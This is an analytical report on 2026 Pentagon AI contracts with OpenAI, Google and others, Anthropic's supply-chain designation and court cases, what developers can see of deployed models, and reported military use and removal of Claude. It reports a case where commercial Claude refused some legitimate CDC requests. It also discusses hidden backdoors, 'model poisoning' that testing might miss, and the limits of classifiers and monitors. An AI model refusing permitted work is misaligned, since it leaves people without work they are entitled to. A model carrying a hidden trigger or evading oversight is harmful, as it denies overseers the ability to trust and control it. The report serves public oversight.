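Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that no American company had received before, according to Noury, a reporter for Military Times. A federal judge later overturned the designation.

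### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on February 27, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company published some of the clauses on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on March 2. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

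OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders had to trust its description of the rest, as The Intercept (2026) objected in March. The contract the government later released does not solve this problem because it is heavily redacted and predates the March additions.

Under the published text, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions for which those rules require a person's approval. Both limits depend on rules that already bind the Pentagon. A source told The Verge, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that every term depends on whether a use is technically legal. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate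 levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to them would not widen the permitted uses. The published clauses support this only in part. The sentence on testing autonomous systems cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The difference began to matter in June, when Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

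### Surveillance and the March amendment

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. Critics asked what constrained monitoring would look like, and whether purchased data counted as private. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that the Pentagon had not asked for analysis of bulk data on Americans and that the agreement did not permit it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to conduct such analysis. Mulligan's claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's reported demand, or with Warren's statement that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information.

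The March 2 amendment is much clearer. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On paper, this covers the data over which the Anthropic talks had failed.

The parties had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also do not rule out what American intelligence law calls incidental collection, which picks up Americans while targeting someone else. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its agreements allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

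OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, which Altman called "a follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI did not quote a contract clause for this assurance. Other military units seem to remain free to use the service for intelligence work, because the February text has a clause on "intelligence activities". The exclusion may also not cover Microsoft's top-secret cloud, through which Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models to intelligence agencies since January 2025. OpenAI did not say in its post whether the limit applies there.

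Criticism also came from inside OpenAI. Its head of robotics resigned and wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### How OpenAI plans to enforce its limits

OpenAI's strongest argument is that its limits rest on how the models are deployed as well as on wording. The deployment is cloud-only, so the models run in data centres and not on edge devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The cloud-only deployment does constrain use, because a drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a data centre. But the military could still use a cloud model earlier, for example to pick targets from images and pass the list to people or other software. OpenAI has not said which cloud hosts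 the models.

OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and promises not to supply models with their guardrails off. It will run and update classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests, and says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI says other labs, by contrast, relied mainly on usage policies, though thezvi reports that Claude Gov also had refusals and classifiers.

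OpenAI's claim that it can verify independently is too strong. A classifier examines only the text of a request and the model's answer, so it cannot show whether an officer really reviewed a list of targets or how a unit obtained the data it pasted in. If the cloud is air-gapped, someone also has to take each classifier update through the government's approvals.

Trump's June memorandum puts further pressure on OpenAI's discretion. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of, disable, or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks a request prevents one use of the system. The Pentagon might decide that the memorandum allows a filter it accepted in the contract, or it might ask OpenAI to give up control. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the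 law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

In its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). According to excerpts reported in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Critics called the limits largely symbolic, and several Google employees objected publicly.

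Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* quotes a statement in which Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security, on industry-standard terms. The full contract is classified.

OpenAI will also place cleared staff with the military, including engineers who help the government and safety researchers "in the loop". The released contract confirms the engineers, but its readable part describes their job as helping staff use the system, not policing it. OpenAI has not said whether its researchers can read prompts or stop a request. A cleared employee who saw a breach could report it to OpenAI colleagues with the right clearance, but could not describe it publicly.

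OpenAI wrote that, as a final remedy, it could end the contract if the government violated the terms, but that it did not expect this to happen. The company would first have to learn of a violation on a network that the government controls. It would also have to accept the commercial risk of leaving, having seen the Pentagon label a competitor a supply-chain risk over a disagreement about terms. The threat of termination is probably more useful in private negotiation than for stopping a particular misuse.

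### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks, and Oracle became the eighth a few hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details, so not every announced agreement was a signed contract.

The Pentagon stated only one term of use, "lawful operational use". It also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions, which suggests that it did not want vendors to set their own limits. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to contract terms similar to Google's. But if Axios is right about the safety settings, at least the Google and OpenAI contracts differ on who controls the filters.

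Michael attributed the number of vendors to the quarrel with Anthropic. He told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon on its terms. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. Both motives could be real, since a buyer with several suppliers depends less on each one and can press each one harder.

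The Pentagon did not publish the contracts or their prices. Warren complained on July 6 that Congress had received no details beyond the lawful-use standard, and asked for answers by July 20. She asked for the full text of each of the eight companies' contracts, with any differences explained, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February 28. She also asked what safeguards the contracts contain on surveillance and autonomous weapons, how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information, and how it compares the accuracy of models for a given use.

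## Court records on what a developer can see after deployment

A developer that sets contractual limits on how its model is used still needs to know whether the customer follows them. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced what appears to be the only public account, given under penalty of perjury, of how much a developer can see on a classified network. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that it could tamper with Claude during a military operation. The government therefore had to explain how Anthropic could do this, and Anthropic had to describe what it could still do to a model after handing it over.

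### The supply-chain designations

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could let someone spy on or disrupt government systems. Hegseth announced one against Anthropic on social media on February 27, 2026, when the contract talks failed. The formal papers, dated March 3, relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress had the Russian software maker Kaspersky and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE in mind when it passed the 2018 act, and Anthropic knew of no earlier § 4713 designation.

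Challenges under § 4713 go straight to an appeals court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Judge Rita Lin heard the § 3252 case in the federal trial court for Northern California. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the § 4713 case.

The two sides disagreed at first about what the designation covered. Hegseth's post barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed the wider ban.

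### What the Pentagon alleged

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote the risk assessment himself. It is four pages long and dated March 2. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it contains the government's whole rationale.

Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He warned that the model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways to make software misbehave). In a March 17 declaration he went further, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

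He also complained about Anthropic's conduct. He said its leaders stated at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. He reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation when speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

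Judge Lin found little in the record about that remark. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and the parties did not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

The remark suggests that an Anthropic executive knew, or thought they knew, something about how the military had used Claude. The information may not have come from the network, since an integrator, a reporter or a cleared colleague could have told the executive. The judge's account of the evidence does not identify the source.

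The government's lawyers also relied on an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic said that it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it disliked the solution.

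The episode is poor evidence of sabotage, but it shows that a safeguard meant for the public can interfere with a government agency's legitimate work, even though nobody at the agency chose it. Anthropic could help correct the mistake quickly on a commercial service, but on a classified network the same mistake might last until the Pentagon approved a replacement.

### What Anthropic swore

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, first gave a declaration (a written statement signed under penalty of perjury) in March 2026. Judge Lin's final order relies on a later version, which describes events in April, and on a declaration from the company's chief science officer.

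According to Ramasamy, Anthropic's role in a Pentagon deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. It cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy, which on these networks is only a contractual promise.

Anthropic made the same points in its April brief to the appeals court and added that it cannot operate or read any classifier or other monitoring system running alongside the deployed model. It wrote that it can influence what the model does for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

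The declaration also describes which protections remain in Claude Gov. The commercial Claude has three: training, which shapes what the model will do; safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene; and the usage policy. Claude Gov keeps the training, but its monitor is much weaker. The monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This confirms thezvi's report of classifiers in Claude Gov, but it also gives some support to OpenAI's criticism of its competitors' safeguards, because nothing outside the model could stop a prohibited request.

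The risk scores may be the most useful detail in the case for an inspector, because they mean that a record of which prompts the monitor rated as risky probably exists on the classified side. The court papers do not specify who can read that record or how long it is kept. An inspector who saw the scores without the prompts could learn how often the monitor rated prompts as risky, but not whether those ratings were justified.

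Ramasamy also described how a new version reaches the network. Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one, instead of sending updates as a maker of ordinary software would. Before anyone uses the new model for operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers carry out security tests and evaluations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline answers and people's answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, though it responds to feedback and requests.

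So the Pentagon tests how a model behaves, even though the cloud accreditation does not require it. That testing is also the government's main protection against a flawed delivery, so a waiver of the kind Hegseth's January strategy allows would give the Pentagon less reason to be confident in each new version.

### How far to trust the account

Anthropic had a strong interest in saying that it had no access, because the case against it depended partly on the claim that it did. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so the Pentagon was well placed to contradict the company. It produced no evidence of a remote connection, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their argument. Michael also said that the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit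 had found any. The evidence that Anthropic could not access the deployed model is about as good as public evidence on a classified system is likely to get.

The account is less complete on what other people can do with the model. Ramasamy swore that a deployed model cannot change "on its own", which is true of any set of weights during inference. The Pentagon or an integrator could still fine-tune the weights with access to them and permission to change them. The judge's summary does not cover whether either can do this, or whether Anthropic would find out. Ramasamy's statement that a Claude model can only be replaced describes how Anthropic supplies its models rather than a technical limit, since fine-tuning does not require a new model.

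The word "direct" also matters because Anthropic could learn about use indirectly, from feedback, requests for a better model, conversations with an integrator, or the Pentagon briefings that the 2025 agreements allowed.

### What the government dropped

Michael's second declaration, dated March 24, came a week after the first. It no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation, and discussed only the risk in model updates. When both sides asked Judge Lin for a final decision, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to follow its own moral and policy judgments.

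The government also made a correction in the appeals case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a May 12 government letter updating statements in its brief and in a declaration, but the entry does not identify the statements.

The revised argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on a remote connection. The developer controls the training, and no one, including the Pentagon, can read a model's intentions from its weights. If a developer trained a model to misbehave only in a rare situation, a test that didn't include that situation would miss the problem. Regular tests with realistic prompts help catch ordinary errors but are less reliable against someone who wants to hide a fault and knows roughly what the testers will ask.

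The argument's weakness is that it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. It said Anthropic was different because the government had lost trust in the company, citing its negotiating position, its criticism in the press, the CDC episode and the executive's remark.

### The ruling in California

Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims on August 27, 2026, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The government had been under her temporary order since March 26.

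The judge found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to Claude once it is in a national security system. She also found that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its own testing would miss a fault in the versions it was using, and that the Pentagon controls when any future version goes into service. Her finding on access rests on Anthropic's declarations, which the government failed to rebut. She did not inspect a system or independently establish how the classified network works.

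She also held that the government had used the designation to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, that it had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and that open disagreement about a contract is not the covert sabotage that § 3252 describes. She doubted that the government's fear was genuine, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

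Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the government in the appeals court, criticized the decision the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that courts may review national security claims, but argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That objection doesn't depend on a kill switch, because a commander may worry about a refusal, a contract dispute or a cancelled supply without believing that the company can access the network.

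### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

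On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if the company could not reach or manipulate the model after deployment. Ordinary training, safety guardrails and contract restrictions could all count as "manipulation" under § 4713 if they risked denying or disrupting what the government needed the system to do.

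The ruling therefore does not support the original claim of a remote switch. It is unclear from the summary whether the majority found that Anthropic had no access or only assumed this for the sake of argument, but the result would be the same either way. The two courts do not conflict on this point. Judge Lin treated the lack of access as a reason to reject the designation, while the D.C. Circuit found enough risk in what Anthropic does before delivery.

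The two courts could reach opposite results on nearly the same facts because § 4713 refers to "any person" while § 3252 refers to an adversary. The majority distinguished Judge Lin's reasoning on this ground without rejecting it. But the courts disagreed about motive. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as harmless error.

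Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a typo for "did not fall", since agreement on that point would be an unlikely reason to dissent. The summary includes no separate finding by her on access.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. In the latest recorded step, on November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). In California, Judge Lin refused the government's request to pause her final order for seven days, and an appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski,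 Farrell and Hefter, 2026). Her injunction blocks the § 3252 designation, but the § 4713 designation remains in effect for now, and the Pentagon can use it to exclude Claude from its contracts.

### OpenAI's different claim

OpenAI says it expects its classifiers and cleared staff to detect whether anyone crosses its red lines. Anthropic has said under oath that it has no such means of checking on Claude Gov.

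Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic supplied a model to other companies' platforms and did not run it afterward. If a cleared OpenAI employee can read classifier alerts inside the network, OpenAI can see things that Anthropic could not. But OpenAI was describing a system it had not yet installed, in a post that was not subject to cross-examination, and the government redacted the contract section on oversight.

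In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" and described much of the related messaging as lies. He was writing about OpenAI, a rival that had just won the work his company was losing, so the memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's system. It carries some weight because he knew from experience how little a developer can see.

The D.C. Circuit's decision may also discourage developers from keeping more control over their models. If a guardrail that disrupts a government function can make its supplier a supply-chain risk, then a developer whose classifier blocks requests is more likely to be treated as one than a developer whose monitor only records scores, as Claude Gov's does. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but a company negotiating its next contract might still prefer to hand over the model with no way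 to see how it is used.

### Who can see what

In the table, "sworn" marks statements from the declarations in the Anthropic case. "Claimed" marks weaker evidence from companies' public statements or from published rules, such as DISA's, about what should happen. The entries for hosts, integrators and operators combine evidence from different deployments, so they may not all hold for any single deployment.

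| What there is to see | Anthropic as developer | OpenAI as developer | Cloud host | Integrator | Government operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version delivered | Yes (sworn) | Yes (claimed) | Yes, it helps test it (sworn) | Yes, where it receives the model (sworn) | Yes, it tests the model (sworn) |
| Prompts and answers | No (sworn) | Classifiers check them; staff access unknown | Staff normally barred (claimed) | Unknown | Yes, in the logs it keeps (claimed) |
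| Risk scores or alerts | No (sworn) | Yes (claimed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Later fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Places where copies are stored | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, it must list data locations (claimed) | Unknown | Yes, from the host's list (claimed) |

The integrator's column is the emptiest, although an integrator may know more than anyone else outside the government. It probably knows which tasks its software supports and might also handle the prompts, but no integrator has given public sworn evidence about either. An agency that could question only one company would probably learn more from the integrator than from the developer, especially about how the model is used.

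The unknowns about fine-tuning also matter, because a developer that is not told about changes cannot confirm that the running model is still the one it delivered. Even with a reference hash from Anthropic, an inspector would need someone on the classified side to compute the hash of the current model file.

### What cleared staff may tell outsiders

Anthropic has held a Top Secret facility clearance since completing an 18-month vetting process, and OpenAI plans to place cleared engineers with the military. Cleared staff may know much more than their companies can say. Before receiving classified information, a person signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, and promises never to disclose the information to anyone unless the government has authorized that recipient or permitted the disclosure in writing. The promise covers spoken and unmarked information and continues after the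 job ends. A signer who is unsure whether information is classified has to ask an official before disclosing it.

A signer who breaks the agreement can lose their clearance and job, and the government can sue for any money earned from the disclosure. Some disclosures are crimes under the Espionage Act and related laws. People with access to the most closely held intelligence sign another agreement that requires them to submit relevant writing for review before publishing it.

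The duty applies to classified information, not to everything that a cleared person knows. Ramasamy, for example, could say publicly in his evidence what his company cannot do, what kind of monitor Claude Gov has, and who tests a new version, without revealing what an analyst typed. Whether the name of a model on a particular network is classified depends on the agency that runs the network, so some engineers may be free to confirm which model a network uses while others are not.

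A clearance also doesn't entitle its holder to all information at that level, only to what they need for official work. An OpenAI engineer who saw a prohibited use could not automatically report the details to the company's lawyers or chief executive, even if they had clearances. The engineer might be able to say, in unclassified terms, that the company should ask the Pentagon about compliance, but even that hint could disclose classified information.

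The law does allow complaints inside the government. Standard Form 312 expressly preserves the statutes that protect reports to Congress and to inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct within agencies. Employees of NSA contractors, for example, can take an "urgent concern" to the Pentagon's inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a violation of law, but not a difference of opinion about policy. An engineer's complaint that the Pentagon had crossed a company's red line without breaking any law might therefore not qualify.

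Cleared employees have no such channel to an international agency. A cleared employee who answered a foreign inspector's questions about a classified deployment without the government's permission would risk prosecution, even if the answers showed that the government was complying. The host state would have to authorize the disclosure in advance and decide which employees could answer and which facts they could discuss.

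## Reported military use and the removal of Claude

Cleared staff cannot describe what they see on a classified network, so most of what the public knows about the military's use of Claude comes from journalists' unnamed sources and a few remarks by Pentagon officials.

### Maven

Palantir operates Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. A BBC story of October 5, 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes the use of Claude in Maven. The BBC interviewed defence contractors, former US defence officials and others familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI, several of them anonymously. They said analysts use Maven to find and organize satellite images, drone footage and other visual data, which then goes to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential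 targets. One source, who had watched Palantir demonstrate Maven, said officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. A sales demonstration is weak evidence of daily practice, though the source may have had other grounds for the claim.

Michael has indirectly confirmed on the record that Claude ran in Maven. On September 10 he told reporters that all of the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He did not list Claude's tasks, so the claim about targets rests mainly on the BBC's sources.

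Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". OpenAI's models had been authorized for Secret work since February 2025, so his remark suggests that the Pentagon had made little use of them at that level.

### The operation against Maduro

The evidence is much thinner for the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats an Al Jazeera report that the military reportedly used Claude in the operation. It names no source and no task. The description would fit whether Claude helped plan the raid or only summarized background reports weeks beforehand.

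Michael complained in court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. If the executive meant the Venezuelan operation, the remark makes the report more likely to be true, but the executive may only have been following up a rumour.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to phase out Claude. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, March 17, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The words about Iran are Bloomberg's paraphrase, but Stanley ran the office responsible for the replacement and spoke under his own name, so this is good evidence that Claude supported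 the operations in some way.

In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, an unnamed source said Claude's main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarizing them, looking for patterns and finding relevant information faster than a human analyst could.

CBS News also quoted Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. He said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. AI was doing analysis that used to take days, he said, with a person still involved. Montgomery was describing AI in general, and his figure counts the output of a whole system of software and staff, so it does not measure what Claude contributed.

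### Version, share of the work and compliance

Most of these reports refer only to "Claude". The BBC's sources also mention Anthropic's Mythos models, but not which network they ran on. Anthropic supplies a new version by replacing the whole model, so reports from March and September may describe different weights.

How much of the work Claude did is also unknown. A target might first appear in a drone image, gain support from reports that Claude summarized, and reach a commander after several analysts had revised the file. The other models in Maven make Claude's share even harder to determine.

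Whether anyone broke Anthropic's usage policy depends on facts outside the software. Asking Claude to suggest targets that officers then approve does not obviously cross Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, if the officers really review them. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one reviewer but perhaps manageable for a few hundred. The reports do not include the number of reviewers or how long each review took.

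The two sides also disagreed about what the limits covered. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said there was considerable gray area around both exclusions. Michael described much wider limits in a CNBC interview on November 20, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge blog article, quotes the interview. If Michael was right about the terms, much of the reported work in Maven may have broken them. But Amodei had listed operational planning among Claude's military uses without complaint, so Michael was probably either describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms or overstating the restrictions.

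### The order to remove Claude

On February 27, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. The Pentagon then moved the deadline twice, according to memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

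| Order | Applied to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | The Pentagon and its contractors | August 27 |
| First memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, March 6 | Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | September 2 |
| Davies's second memo, April 2 | The same | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory memo, July 9 | The laboratory's contractors | September 1 |

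Davies's two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier. The old wording still appeared that month in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice from the weapons maker General Atomics to its suppliers.

Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that the March memo told officials to start with the systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. An order covering every Pentagon system would naturally put the most sensitive ones first, so this doesn't prove that Claude was running in them.

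Davies also allowed exemptions past the deadline for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. A unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only she could approve it. Outsiders therefore could not assume that all use would end at the deadline.

### What contractors had to certify

Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the deadline. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown on July 15, describes the result as a patchwork. Different offices sent forms with different questions and deadlines, and some main contractors wrote their own versions for their subcontractors.

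The simplest forms had one box for companies that used Anthropic's products on a Pentagon contract and another for those that did not. Mayer Brown had seen forms worded so poorly that a company could arguably tick either box. Longer questionnaires asked whether any subcontractor used Claude, whether any product delivered to the Pentagon depended on it, and whether the company planned to adopt it later. Many of these cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Some main contractors let subcontractors either certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a full audit or admit using them and provide a plan to remove them by a fixed date.

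A criminal penalty gives companies a strong reason to answer carefully, but they may not know the answer. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not realize that an application depends on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that a contractor might struggle to rule out having open-source code from Anthropic.

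The certificates are much weaker evidence about model weights. Most contractors that use Claude send requests to a computer run by someone else and have never held the weights, so they could truthfully certify that they had removed Claude without deleting a single copy of the model. Only the few companies that host or integrate the classified version might hold a copy. Whether their certificates cover a dormant weights file on a backup disk may depend on how each form defines "product".

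### "About 90%"

Michael said on September 10 that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The quotation does not specify what the 90% is a share of. Bloomberg's report, republished as Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), describes it as a share of the Pentagon's "classified AI workload". Workload could be measured in requests, applications or users, and the percentage could differ greatly depending on the measure. If nine of ten applications had switched to another model but the tenth handled most of the requests, most requests would still go to Claude. Every copy of the weights could also still be on the servers.

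On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement for its article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran.

The September 29 deadline fell in the same week, so the official and the sources could all be right about the final stage. Their accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael had said that Maven's work moved months earlier, while the BBC's sources said Claude was still widely used and was part of Maven. Some of the sources were former officials, whose knowledge may have been out of date. Michael may also have counted a program as moved once a replacement was available, even if some analysts still chose Claude.

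Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC and could not have settled the matter, since Ramasamy had already sworn that the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model after delivering it.

Michael later ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in comments to The Information, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He was less firm on CNBC in November, when an interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker quoted him as saying that the Pentagon was not using it for "sort of war activities", for its supply chain or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do.

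This answer is narrower than the October statement. It would be true whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude completely or some offices still used it for other work. That work could involve Mythos, which can find and patch weaknesses in software. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael had told CNBC in May that the government was handling Mythos as "a separate national security moment". Michael may have been speaking loosely when he gave the narrower answer in a live interview, so it is only weak evidence of continued use.

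### Stopping use and destroying weights

An integrator can stop using a model by changing a setting so that requests from Maven go to another model. Claude would stay on the servers and could be used again if someone changed the setting back.

Uninstalling Claude would remove the program that runs it and, normally, the weights that the program loads. Copies of the weights could remain in backups, in another cloud region, on a test system, or on the disk used to carry them across the air gap. To destroy the weights, the operator has to find every copy, including any that a customer fine-tuned. Encryption makes this easier because destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, but any decrypted copies would remain usable.

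Each step would leave different evidence. Logs could show that requests to Claude had stopped, and a scan of the servers could show that the software was not on them. Deletion records could show that the operator had destroyed each copy on its list, but not that the list was complete. A search for files with Anthropic's reference hash would miss a fine-tuned copy.

The Pentagon's October statement concerned the use of Claude. Davies's memos and the Air Force laboratory's letter went further and required its removal, but none of these documents states that anyone destroyed the weights. Michael had warned that Claude might contain hidden backdoors, which would be a reason to delete it. But the Pentagon might also want a fallback, and the government's lawyers may have wanted to keep a copy while the Anthropic cases continued, because parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence.

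### Pauses and corrections across an air gap

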